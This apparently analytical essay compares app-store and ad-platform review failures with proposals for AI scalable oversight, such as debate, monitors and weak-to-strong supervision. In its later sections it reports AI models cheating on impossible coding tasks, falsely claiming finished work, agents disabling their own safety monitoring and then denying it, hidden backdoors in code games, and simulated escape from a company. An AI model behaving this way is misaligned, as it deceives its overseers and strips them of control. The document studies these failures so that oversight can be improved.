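Those figures are too optimistic for a scanner that simply runs again. A scanner that missed a skill last week will probably miss it again this week if neither has changed, and the skill could stay up indefinitely. Rechecking helps most when the item has changed, the scanner has improved, or users have started to complain.

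Restrictions don't depend on detecting harm. Codex's sandbox blocks an unauthorised upload even if a reviewer would not have recognised it as harmful. But it also blocks harmless network requests, and frustrated users switch to full access or write broad rules, which reopens the gap. A restriction therefore has to be narrow enough that users will tolerate it.

Restrictions matter more for coding agents than for app stores, because a later check can't bring back leaked data. Anthropic now includes sending code or secrets to outside services among the actions that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. A user who still wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

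## Finding out what was wrongly approved

Later checks can fix only the false approvals that somebody finds. A developer whose app Apple wrongly rejects can appeal, but the developer of a wrongly approved fraudulent app stays quiet, and the victims may never connect their losses to the app.

Platforms therefore know about only some of their false approvals. PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* gives figures from Apple's latest report under the EU's Digital Services Act. In the first half of 2026, Apple removed apps that had been downloaded nearly 260 million times and ads that had appeared 12.3 million times. Some of the apps may have been harmless when Apple approved them. Neither figure includes harmful apps or ads that nobody had noticed by the end of June.

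### What enforcement totals leave open

Companies mostly publish how much they blocked. Apple rejected 1.93 million of 7.77 million submissions in 2024, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*, and 2.09 million in 2025. Rejections rose by 8%, but submissions rose by 17%, so the rejection rate fell from 24.9% to 23.0%. Developers may have become more careful, or reviewers more lenient. Many of the rejections had little to do with danger. Apple cited the performance section of its guidelines, which covers problems such as crashes, in 1.35 million rejections and the safety section in 151,000.

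Google Play's total fell instead, from 2.36 million rule-breaking apps that Google reported blocking in 2024 to 1.75 million in 2025. Google (2026) presents the 2025 figure as a clear result of its safety work. If every block is correct, the number blocked equals the number of bad apps submitted multiplied by recall, and Google publishes neither. The table uses an assumed recall of 90% in 2024 to show how much the possible explanations for the drop can differ.

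| | Bad apps submitted | Recall | Blocked | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (assumed) | 2.62 million | 90% | 2.36 million | 0.26 million |
| 2025, if fraudsters gave up | 1.94 million | 90% | 1.75 million | 0.19 million |
| 2025, if detection got worse | 2.62 million | 67% | 1.75 million | 0.87 million |

The published total is the same in both cases, but false approvals fell by a quarter in one and more than tripled in the other. Google may also have blocked fewer acceptable apps, which would lower the total without affecting users' safety.

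A rising total is also hard to interpret. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that Google blocked or removed 63% more ads in 2025 than in 2024 but suspended 36% fewer advertiser accounts. Google says it cut mistaken suspensions by 80%, which may explain part of that drop. The rise in blocked ads could be due to better detection, more bad ads, or suspected advertisers staying on the platform long enough to submit more of them.

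### The denominator behind "over 99%"

The meaning of a percentage depends on what the company divides by. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* says that Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads and stopped over 99% of them before anyone saw them. Further down, the same page says Google stopped "over 99% of policy-violating ads", and Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* repeats this broader claim. The two claims are equivalent only if Google eventually caught every ad that violated its policies.

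Let $B$ be the number of bad ads blocked before they run, $R$ the number removed afterwards, and $M$ the number never caught. Then

$$\text{published share} = \frac{B}{B+R}, \qquad \text{share of all bad ads} = \frac{B}{B+R+M}.$$

By Google's figures, $R$ is at most 83 million ads. If Google never caught another billion bad ads, it stopped about 88% of all bad ads in time. With four billion uncaught, the share falls to about 67%. These values of $M$ are invented, but the published figures don't rule them out.

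A platform can also improve its published share by checking live ads less. If Google stopped checking ads once they were running, $R$ would drop to zero and the share would reach 100%. Searching harder and finding more bad ads that were already live would lower the share.

Amazon's equivalent figure could also rise because Amazon wrongly blocked more listings. In its last Brand Protection Report, Amazon said it had blocked more than 99% of "suspected infringing listings" before a brand had to report them. The successor report for 2025 raises this to 99.9%, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon positions itself as frontline defender against counterfeits*. The denominator is all suspected listings, which presumably include honest ones that Amazon blocked by mistake. If Amazon blocked ten times as many listings and brands kept reporting the same number, the share would rise from 99% to 99.9% even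 if every additional block were wrong.

VAB, a trade group for television and video advertising, complains that Google doesn't report how long scam ads ran or how many people saw them, according to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026). VAB's members compete with Google for advertising, but the complaint is fair. Apple's EU report includes exposure figures but no precision or recall for Apple's automated tools. Apple argues that these measures don't apply because people make the final decisions. But software detected the problem first in 63% of the actions Apple took on its own initiative, so anything the software missed may never have reached a person.

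Even compulsory reporting can produce figures that don't match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared platforms' EU reports with the individual decisions they file in an EU database. Meta described extensive automated moderation in its reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database.

### Pinterest's random samples

A platform can estimate what it missed by examining a random sample of what it approved. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has done this every day for over a year. Pinterest measures prevalence as the share of views that went to rule-breaking content, so a rule-breaking image counts for more the more often it is viewed.

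Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain very few of them. Pinterest gives each item a sampling weight based on its views and on a risk score from its existing safety models, so that popular and suspicious items are more likely to be sampled. A small constant in the formula lets items with very low risk scores still be chosen. A language model then judges each sampled item against the written policy.

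Such a sample contains far more violations than the site as a whole, so Pinterest corrects for the way it was drawn. Each item counts by the inverse of its chance of selection. If item $i$ had $v_i$ views and a chance $p_i$ of selection, and $y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\text{prevalence} \approx \frac{\sum_i v_i\,y_i/p_i}{\sum_i v_i/p_i}.$$

Suppose a site shows 10,000 images and its risk model flags 100 of them as suspicious. The site samples half of the suspicious images (50) and 1% of the others (99). It finds 20 violations among the suspicious images and one among the rest. The unweighted share is 21 out of 149, or 14%, which is much too high because the site oversampled suspicious images. To correct for this, it counts each violation among the suspicious images as two and the other violation as 100. That gives an estimated 140 violations in 10,000 images,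 or 1.4%. A plain random sample of the same size would have contained only about two violations.

Most of that estimate comes from a single image that the risk model rated as safe. The estimate would have been 0.4% if the sample had missed that image, and 2.4% if it had included one more like it. Dobi and colleagues warn of this effect when violations are rare. Pinterest reduces it by taking large samples, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, and averaging over a week. It can then usually detect a relative change in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%.

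Pinterest can afford samples this large because the language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Weighting by risk also raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of six to eleven. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can examine the method but can't tell how much harmful content gets through.

A platform that sampled approved items could also estimate its recall, which is missing from Google's and Amazon's reports. Suppose it correctly blocks 8 million bad ads and approves 100 million ads, and a random sample shows that 2% of the approved ads break the rules. It has missed about 2 million of roughly 10 million bad ads, so its recall is about 80%.

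### When the labelling model has the same blind spots

The weights correct for how Pinterest chose the sample, but they can't correct wrong labels. If the labelling model recognises a share $r$ of violations and wrongly labels a share $f$ of acceptable items as violations, then

$$\text{measured} = r \times \text{true} + f\,(1-\text{true}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{true} = \frac{\text{measured} - f}{r - f}.$$

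Dobi and colleagues offer this correction as an option, but Pinterest prefers to monitor $r$ and $f$ and leave the main figure uncorrected. When violations are rare, small errors have a large effect. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, $r$ at 90% and $f$ at 0.5%, the measured prevalence is about 0.59%, nearly six times too high. The formula recovers the true prevalence when given the correct $r$ and $f$, but if the platform estimated $f$ at 0.4%, it would get 0.21%, still more than double the true figure.

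Shared blind spots lower the estimate instead. In the earlier example of two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5, the second caught 90% of all violations but only 45% of those that got past the first. If the second were the labelling model, correcting for its 90% recall would still leave the estimate at half the true figure. If a new kind of violation appeared that neither could recognise, measured prevalence would stay steady while the harm grew.

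Pinterest has some protection against this. Its enforcement models influence which items enter the sample but don't label them, and the language model must meet a standard on examples labelled by policy experts. In those tests, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5% of human reviewers' score. But separate systems can still make related errors. Expert-labelled examples can also give false reassurance if they are mainly violations already caught, and Dobi and colleagues don't explain how Pinterest chose them.

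The more useful safeguard is the human recheck of a random part of each day's sample, which can include violations that both models missed. But if the models miss violations in one of every 5,000 items, a person who rechecks 1,000 randomly chosen items has only about an 18% chance of seeing any. Seeded tests would provide more cases, but only of the kinds somebody thought to plant.

### Outside audits of ad review

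The most detailed public measurement of both error rates is now several years old. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million ads from 215,030 Facebook pages, collected between July 2020 and February 2021. Facebook required advertisers to declare political ads and looked for undeclared ones. The audit measured how accurately Facebook identified undeclared political ads within 14 days of their first appearance.

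Facebook detected 32,487 undeclared political ads and missed 116,963, a recall of 22%. It also wrongly flagged about 40,191 ads that weren't political. The false-rejection rate, calculated from the study's totals, was only about 0.14%, but there were so many ordinary ads that more than half of Facebook's detections were mistakes, a precision of 45%. Performance was much worse outside the United States, and in some countries Facebook's miss rate for clearly political pages was up to 53 times the American rate.

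These figures describe only part of the pipeline. If Facebook caught an undeclared ad before it ran, the ad never appeared in the public Ad Library, so the audit couldn't count it. Facebook would have needed to catch about a million more undeclared ads at that stage for its overall recall to reach 90%. The count of wrong flags is based on the assumption that the error rate found in the United States applied everywhere. The count of missed ads is based on Facebook's rule that clearly political pages must declare all their ads, and some of those ads may not have looked political on their own.

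The audit also shows how easily evidence of false approvals disappears. Facebook kept ads it knew were political in its library for seven years, but an undetected political ad vanished from the library once it stopped running. Its official data tool for researchers returned only ads already known to be political, so anyone relying on it would have found no undetected ads. Le Pochat and colleagues therefore had to collect the pages' active ads about once a day.

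Researchers can measure false rejections more easily than false approvals, because they can submit harmless ads and count how many are blocked. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) did this before the 2018 US elections with ads for national parks, Veterans Day events, and similar subjects. Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238, and Google blocked none. Google's result could mean that its review was accurate or that it was barely enforcing the policy. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it submitted no ads that broke the rules. Publishing deceptive ads as a test could harm the people who see them.

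A later audit, *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024), covered 16 countries using data that EU law requires Meta to provide. It estimated that Meta acted on only 7.7% of undeclared political ads, and that over 60% of the ads Meta did treat as political fell outside its own guidelines. This doesn't prove that Meta got worse after 2021, because the two studies covered different countries and identified political ads in different ways.

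Alliance4Europe's audit *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) reports that Meta repeatedly removed individual ads from a campaign in Hungary, but the campaign stayed visible almost continuously for 50 days, with up to 17 ads for one video running at once. Each removal adds to the enforcement total, so a platform that removes the same video 17 times can look more effective than one that blocks it the first time.

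Outside researchers also recently audited Google's ad review. NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* mentions fake virus warnings among the ads that got through. *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* (Antipov, 2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that researchers used Gemma, an AI model released by Google, to examine 188,000 ads. The deceptive ones had received about 100 million impressions.

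"Thousands" out of 188,000 means at least about 1% of the ads examined. This is compatible with Google's 99%, because the audit looked at ads that had passed review and Google's figure covers ads it caught. The 1% would apply to Google's ads as a whole only if the researchers' collection was representative. If Gemma's judgements were right, Google had the technology to recognise many of these ads. It may have decided that running such a model on every ad was too expensive, or set its threshold too high to block them.

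### User reports and appeals

Users can catch false approvals that every automated check missed, but their reports help only if the platform acts on them. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, according to internal documents seen by Reuters. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%. These reports concerned private messages, which no reviewer had approved, so the 96% doesn't apply directly to ads.

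People can lose money when a platform misses reports about an account. In one case, hackers took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. By the time Meta took it offline, at least five of the recruiter's military contacts had lost money, including one who lost C$40,000. Meta declined to comment.

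Ignoring reports also makes them a worse measure of harm, because people who never get a response may stop sending them. Even when platforms handle reports well, many users won't complain about content they went looking for. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports across Pinterest's policies. Google says it acted on more than four times as many user reports about ads in 2025 as in 2024, but doesn't say how many valid reports it didn't act on.

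Developers' appeals are a better source of information on false rejections, though they don't give an error rate. In 2025 Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It received 10,127 appeals against developer account terminations and restored 499 accounts, or about 5%. Apple says most of these appeals fail because the cases involve fraud or illegality.

Apple's EU figures for early 2026 look quite different. Of the decisions people challenged, Apple wholly or partly reversed 32% of the 828 that removed or restricted content, but only 2.2% of the 370 that suspended or terminated accounts. The success rate evidently depends on who complains and about what. Only 370 people challenged an account decision, although Apple had terminated 3.6 million accounts. Most of those accounts were probably fraudulent, but some honest owners may have thought an appeal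 wasn't worth the effort.

### Verdicts that become training data

An uncorrected mistake can also affect later decisions when a platform trains its AI on human verdicts, as Google does for ads. Google doesn't describe how errors might spread this way, so what follows is an inference.

Suppose fraudsters submit 1,000 ads for a new kind of scam. The AI flags 400 for human review, and the reviewers recognise 360 as scams and clear the other 40. The remaining 600 run without human review. If the platform trains its next model only on the reviewed ads, 10% of the examples of this scam will have the wrong label, and the model will learn nothing from the 600 that the old one missed. If the platform also treats every ad that drew no complaint as acceptable, up to 640 of the 1,000 scam ads will be labelled acceptable in the training data. The new model could then be worse at catching this scam than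 the old one.

Complaints won't necessarily fix this. Suppose they lead the platform to correct half of its false rejections but only 4% of its false approvals. The remaining errors will mostly teach the next model to approve. The company might welcome the change at first, since complaints from advertisers would fall.

Information from outside the review process can interrupt this cycle. Amazon trains its systems on valid infringement notices from brands and on customer complaints, some of which concern listings that those systems wrongly approved. This works best for violations that a brand or buyer can recognise, since customers will rarely complain about a counterfeit good enough to fool them.

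Random samples of approved items can fill some of that gap, but it matters who labels them. If a model labelled them and the platform trained its reviewer on those labels, the reviewer would get better at catching only what the labelling model recognises. The measured prevalence of violations would fall towards zero, but violations that neither model recognises would stay up. If human experts labelled the samples instead, the reviewer could learn to catch some of these.

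## Which failures carry over to proposals for scalable oversight

A platform failure is likely to recur in AI oversight if the condition that produced it also holds there. For example, proxy checks fail when nobody can measure the real standard directly and submitters gain by passing the check, which can happen outside ad and app review. By contrast, a threshold chosen to protect advertising revenue arises only where someone earns money from the ads.

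The table applies this test to five kinds of AI oversight. Its entries are inferences from how each method works. The first four methods mainly produce training signals, while AI monitoring checks a deployed agent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar distinction between training and deployment. The distinction matters here because a false approval during deployment lets one bad action through, whereas a false approval during training rewards the behaviour behind the action and may make it more common.

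| Failure and the condition behind it | AI feedback in training | Debate | Task decomposition | Weak-to-strong supervision | AI monitoring of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly set threshold: whoever sets it bears only some of the costs, or the scores are inaccurate | Partly: the judge blocks nothing, but inaccurate scores reward the wrong behaviour | Partly: picking a side needs no threshold, but acting on the verdict does | Partly: each part needs its own pass mark | Partly: the strong model may copy a lenient supervisor | Yes: the monitor must allow or block each action |
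| Rubber-stamping: the reviewer expects a pass, and refusing takes effort | Rarely: a model doesn't tire, but it can learn from people's careless approvals | Partly: the judge may defer to the side the model favours | Yes, if people check a long series of parts | Only if careless people supply the labels | Partly: the monitor reads every request, but people may trust its approvals too much |
| Proxy check: nobody can measure the real standard, and passing brings a reward | Yes: training rewards whatever the judge likes | Yes, if false arguments can be more persuasive | Yes: every part can pass while the whole fails | Yes: the strong model can learn the supervisor's errors | Partly: more so if the company trains the agent on the monitor's verdicts |
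| Shared errors: reviewer and submitter have similar training | Yes: the judge is often a related model | Yes: neither debater raises a flaw that both overlook | Yes, if one model does all the parts | Partly: a weaker model's errors may differ more | Yes, if the same model acts and monitors |
| Gap between stages: something changes after approval, or no stage checks it | Yes: the model later meets situations unlike its training | Partly: the verdict covers an answer, not its later use | Yes: nobody may check how the parts fit together | Yes: researchers can test it only on tasks with known answers | Yes: some actions never reach the monitor |
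| Unseen false approvals: nobody later learns the right answer | Yes: the mistake becomes part of the model | Yes, on questions with no answer key | Yes, unless someone can check the final result | Yes: the method is meant for work people can't grade | Partly: users notice a deleted file but may not notice leaked data |

The failure that carries over most directly to scalable oversight is the false approval that nobody notices, because work that people can't check before approval is usually just as hard to check afterwards. Rubber-stamping by machines carries over least, since a model can read its thousandth case as carefully as its first.

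### A threshold that learns from harm

Overman and Bayati propose adjusting the level of caution automatically, using the harm that actually occurs, rather than leaving a monitor's threshold to the company's judgement. In their method, several overseers score each action an agent might take and compare it with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from the fallback's, the larger its penalty. The system then picks the action that best balances usefulness against penalty.

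A number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. After each action, the system updates it:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the observed loss, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. The user chooses $\alpha$, the rate of harm they will tolerate, and $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha$ at 1%, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ by as much as 99 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was trying to misbehave, and the rate of violations closely matched the target.

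The guarantee covers only the harm that the system detects. If it detects half the harmful actions, the true rate could settle at 2% instead of 1%. If it detects a tenth, the true rate could reach 10% while the system still appears to be on target. The method could therefore correct a company's bias towards approval, but only where later checks already find most of the false approvals. It also needs a safe fallback, and doing nothing isn't always safe when an agent is halfway through a task.

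### Deferring to a model that is usually right

People tend to accept answers from a system they expect to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people oversee such a system. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then discussed each question with an older OpenAI model and gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually right. The researchers had chosen each person's four questions so that the model's own answer was correct on three.

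The participants got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time. The model was wrong in 192 cases, and participants found the right answer in 72 of them, or 38%. The overall figures imply that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. The 38% overstates their ability to catch errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model happened to argue for the correct answer during the conversation.

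Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate. They reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no reliable benefit overall. A follow-up analysis found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong. This is mildly encouraging for debate, since oversight is meant to catch those cases, but the result needs repeating in a study designed to test it.

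More time and outside sources didn't solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without were right 74% of the time. Neither group did better than if they had simply accepted the model's answers. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

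Earlier experiments on debate had more encouraging results. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges in those experiments were more accurate after hearing two models argue than after hearing a single model that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But a judge has good reason to be suspicious of such a model. Someone overseeing a real system usually knows that it is right far more than half the time, which makes deferring to it more sensible but also more dangerous.

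Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than the model or people alone. They concluded that the participants' own knowledge probably explained part of the gain, because participants could answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person does. Recchia and colleagues' own studies used old models and people without relevant expertise, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Many of the participants who overcame a wrong answer did so by getting the model to contradict itself, so the task could be harder with newer models if they contradict themselves less often.

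A machine judge does not tire, but the people who rely on it face a similar problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight becomes part of the training data. The resulting error would be the same kind a platform would make by training its next ad reviewer on careless verdicts. They present this loop as a possibility and did not measure it.

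Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of an AI company's research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody can, the company would stop developing that piece until somebody can. This audit would reveal rubber-stamping that an approval record can't show, but it would take time from the company's most knowledgeable staff, and it is untested.

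### When the submitter outgrows its reviewer

AI oversight may have to work when the submitter is more capable than the reviewer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly success declines as that gap grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the models' skill in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and compared these with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

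In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion. In the debate game, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In the backdoor game, the opponent hides a flaw in a program that must still pass its tests, and the overseer looks for the flaw. In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company while another model narrates events.

| Game | Who gains more as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
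|---|---|---|
| Mafia | The overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | The overseer; the debaters' results hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | The opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargame | The overseer; the opponent's results hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate at this gap is much higher than the other games' rates, but barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so 13.5% in Mafia may reflect more skill than 51.7% in debate. The encouraging finding about debate is that judges did better as their own skill increased and no worse as the debaters' skill increased, though this didn't hold on every set of questions.

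The percentages are estimates from lines fitted to the game results. In the backdoor games the models played, even the strongest opponents won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents did better mainly because more of their flaws worked, and they weren't better at hiding the ones that did. The 10% estimate assumes that the trend continues as models improve, and it is based on models from 2025 or earlier that were following instructions to misbehave.

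One proposed answer to a large gap is to climb it in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If the opponent's skill at the game exceeds the overseer's by $d$ Elo points, the overseer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}.$$

Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, the first overseer has a 50% chance against the final model. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer has a 76% chance at each step and a 58% chance overall. With four steps, the overall chance drops back to 52%. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. So extra steps help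 only if the game favours the overseer, and even then too many steps lower the overall chance.

A company can also avoid the gap by using its strongest model as the reviewer. Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 at launch, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted. But a reviewer as capable as the submitter is more likely to share its errors. In the earlier comparison of models as judges, small models made nearly independent errors but were often wrong. An AI developer therefore has to choose between a reviewer that is less capable than the submitter and one that is more likely to make the same mistakes.

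Weak-to-strong supervision uses a weaker model to train a stronger one and relies on the stronger model to outperform its supervisor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the main result, from Burns and colleagues, that a strong model trained on a weaker one's labels did better than its supervisor but didn't reach its full ability with simple training. Some of the supervisor's mistakes therefore didn't carry over. Researchers can identify the mistakes that did carry over when a task has an answer key, but the method is meant for tasks without one.

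### When many pieces of evidence share one mistake

Shared errors could do the most damage in a judgement about whether a whole model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next model isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

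In their example, agents write ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe, but all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and that each study's result is always reassuring if the model is safe and reassuring half the time if it is scheming. If the ten studies are independent and all reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

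Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it. These numbers are invented, but the same effect made nine AI judges worth about two independent votes. The assessment can be far too confident even if none of the individual papers contains a mistake.

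Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to make this worse, because agents share training and weights and can produce far more papers than people can read. If agents were trained to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes would also mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. The paper argues this without reporting an experiment, but it cites some current warning signs. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task 29% of the time.

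Neither debate nor task decomposition clearly solves this problem. With decomposition, a judge can answer a separate question about each paper, but somebody must still combine the answers, and existing methods have no good way to account for hidden connections between them. Some of the smaller questions are also hard. A judge might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts could reasonably disagree. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that methods for grading each step of a model's reasoning have a related limit, since they work best in fields such as mathematics, where each step has a checkable answer. It also describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use.

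An independent standard can reduce shared errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only check code against the code itself, so it can't tell whether the code does what somebody wanted. That is a little too strong, since models recognised most of their own security flaws in the earlier tests. But a written specification gives the reviewer a standard that the code's writer didn't produce. Nobody has written an equally clear specification for an honest AI, so this remedy works better for pull requests than for safety assessments.

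### Advantages that AI developers have over platforms

Unlike an app store, an AI developer controls the system that submits work for review. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. OpenAI found that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

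These failures arose from a gap between testing and use, much like an app that behaves well only during review. But a developer can retrain a model and do something close to putting it through the same review a thousand times to see how often a failure gets past. Apple can't do either with a fraudster. *v and v takes on pacing the frontier*, by an engineer with decades of experience testing chips and self-driving cars, proposes a "rewind-fix-check loop" for OpenAI's recent incidents. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning and study its internal workings, while platforms seldom have anything comparable for the people who submit ads.

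The absence of outside fraudsters also removes some causes of failure, but others can occur without an adversary. Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient when judging their own work, even though these models were very unlikely to be scheming. They warn against asking an agent to rate its own actions in a follow-up question, which is an easy way to build a monitor but is likely to make the monitor less effective.

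Meta earns money from the scam ads it approves, but an AI company doesn't get paid for each dangerous command its monitor approves. The AI company therefore has less incentive to approve a single action than to approve the release of a whole model.

Platforms can undo many of their mistakes. A research laboratory can do the same while a model is still in a closed test, but it loses this ability as the model gets more access to the outside world.

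### Where AI oversight is harder

Training can push a model towards whatever its reviewer misses. An advertiser learns from a handful of rejections, but training may adjust a model after many thousands of verdicts. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training, which could have taught them to write reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. OpenAI could examine the affected models afterwards, which is an advantage over platforms, and it concluded that the effect was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged in its outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern.

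A submitter may also be able to alter the system that reviews it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An app developer can mislead Apple's reviewers but normally can't change their software, whereas a coding agent inside an AI company may work on the same computers as its monitor, and sometimes on the monitor's code. Keeping the agent and monitor separate is a matter of access control, which a more accurate reviewer won't provide by itself.

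The largest difference is what happens after a serious mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers from errors because later experiments expose them. A developer that released a scheming model after a mistaken safety assessment might not get the chance to correct the error. Engels and colleagues express this risk as a half-life. If oversight fails permanently with probability $p$ each time a developer relies on it, the chance that the developer still has control after $k$ rounds is $(1-p)^k$. Control is more likely lost than kept after seven rounds if $p$ is 10%, and after 69 rounds if $p$ is 1%.

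That calculation assumes that $p$ stays the same and that no failure is recoverable, which may be too pessimistic for early rounds with less capable models. If Apple's reviewers missed 1% of bad apps, Apple would rightly consider that an excellent result, but the calculation still shows that an error rate acceptable to a platform could be far too high here.

### Does deployed review count as scalable oversight?

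People who build and study these systems disagree about whether any company already uses scalable oversight. Trębacz presents OpenAI's code reviewer as an example of it in use. Bodkin and colleagues write that research on the formal methods shows progress in limited settings, but that no leading AI company has been documented using them in production.

Trębacz and Bodkin and colleagues can both be right, because they use "scalable oversight" differently. For Trębacz, it covers anything that helps human checking keep pace with AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues cite two older definitions. Amodei and colleagues meant making good use of limited human oversight when training a model, and Bowman and colleagues meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A tool that saves engineers time doesn't automatically meet the definition from Bowman and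 colleagues. It comes closer when the engineer can't easily tell whether the tool is right.

The boundary is less clear than "no documented case" suggests. Trębacz says developers' responses to the reviewer could also provide training signals for recursive reward modelling, a formal method in which models trained on human judgements help people supervise other models. But Trębacz doesn't describe OpenAI running the complete method. Bodkin and colleagues do accept that companies apply AI control techniques to working agents. Auto-review would probably count as AI control under their classification, though it isn't designed to stop a scheming model.

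*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) offers a more practical test of whether governance keeps up as agents become more capable. Its conditions include that governing each change takes less and less effort and that coverage grows with what the agents do. It leaves the final decision on important matters to accountable people. Auto-review does well on effort because it rarely interrupts anyone, but less well on coverage because it doesn't check work inside the sandbox.

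How much the platform record can show about scalable oversight depends on how the term is defined. If it includes automated code review, that review's misses are direct evidence about the field. If it covers only the formal methods, the misses are evidence about a neighbouring practice, and most of the evidence on debate comes from laboratory games and quizzes. Bodkin and colleagues give a reason to take code review seriously even under the narrower definition. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does, and volume also caused the App Store's problems.

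### Can platform safety teams help?

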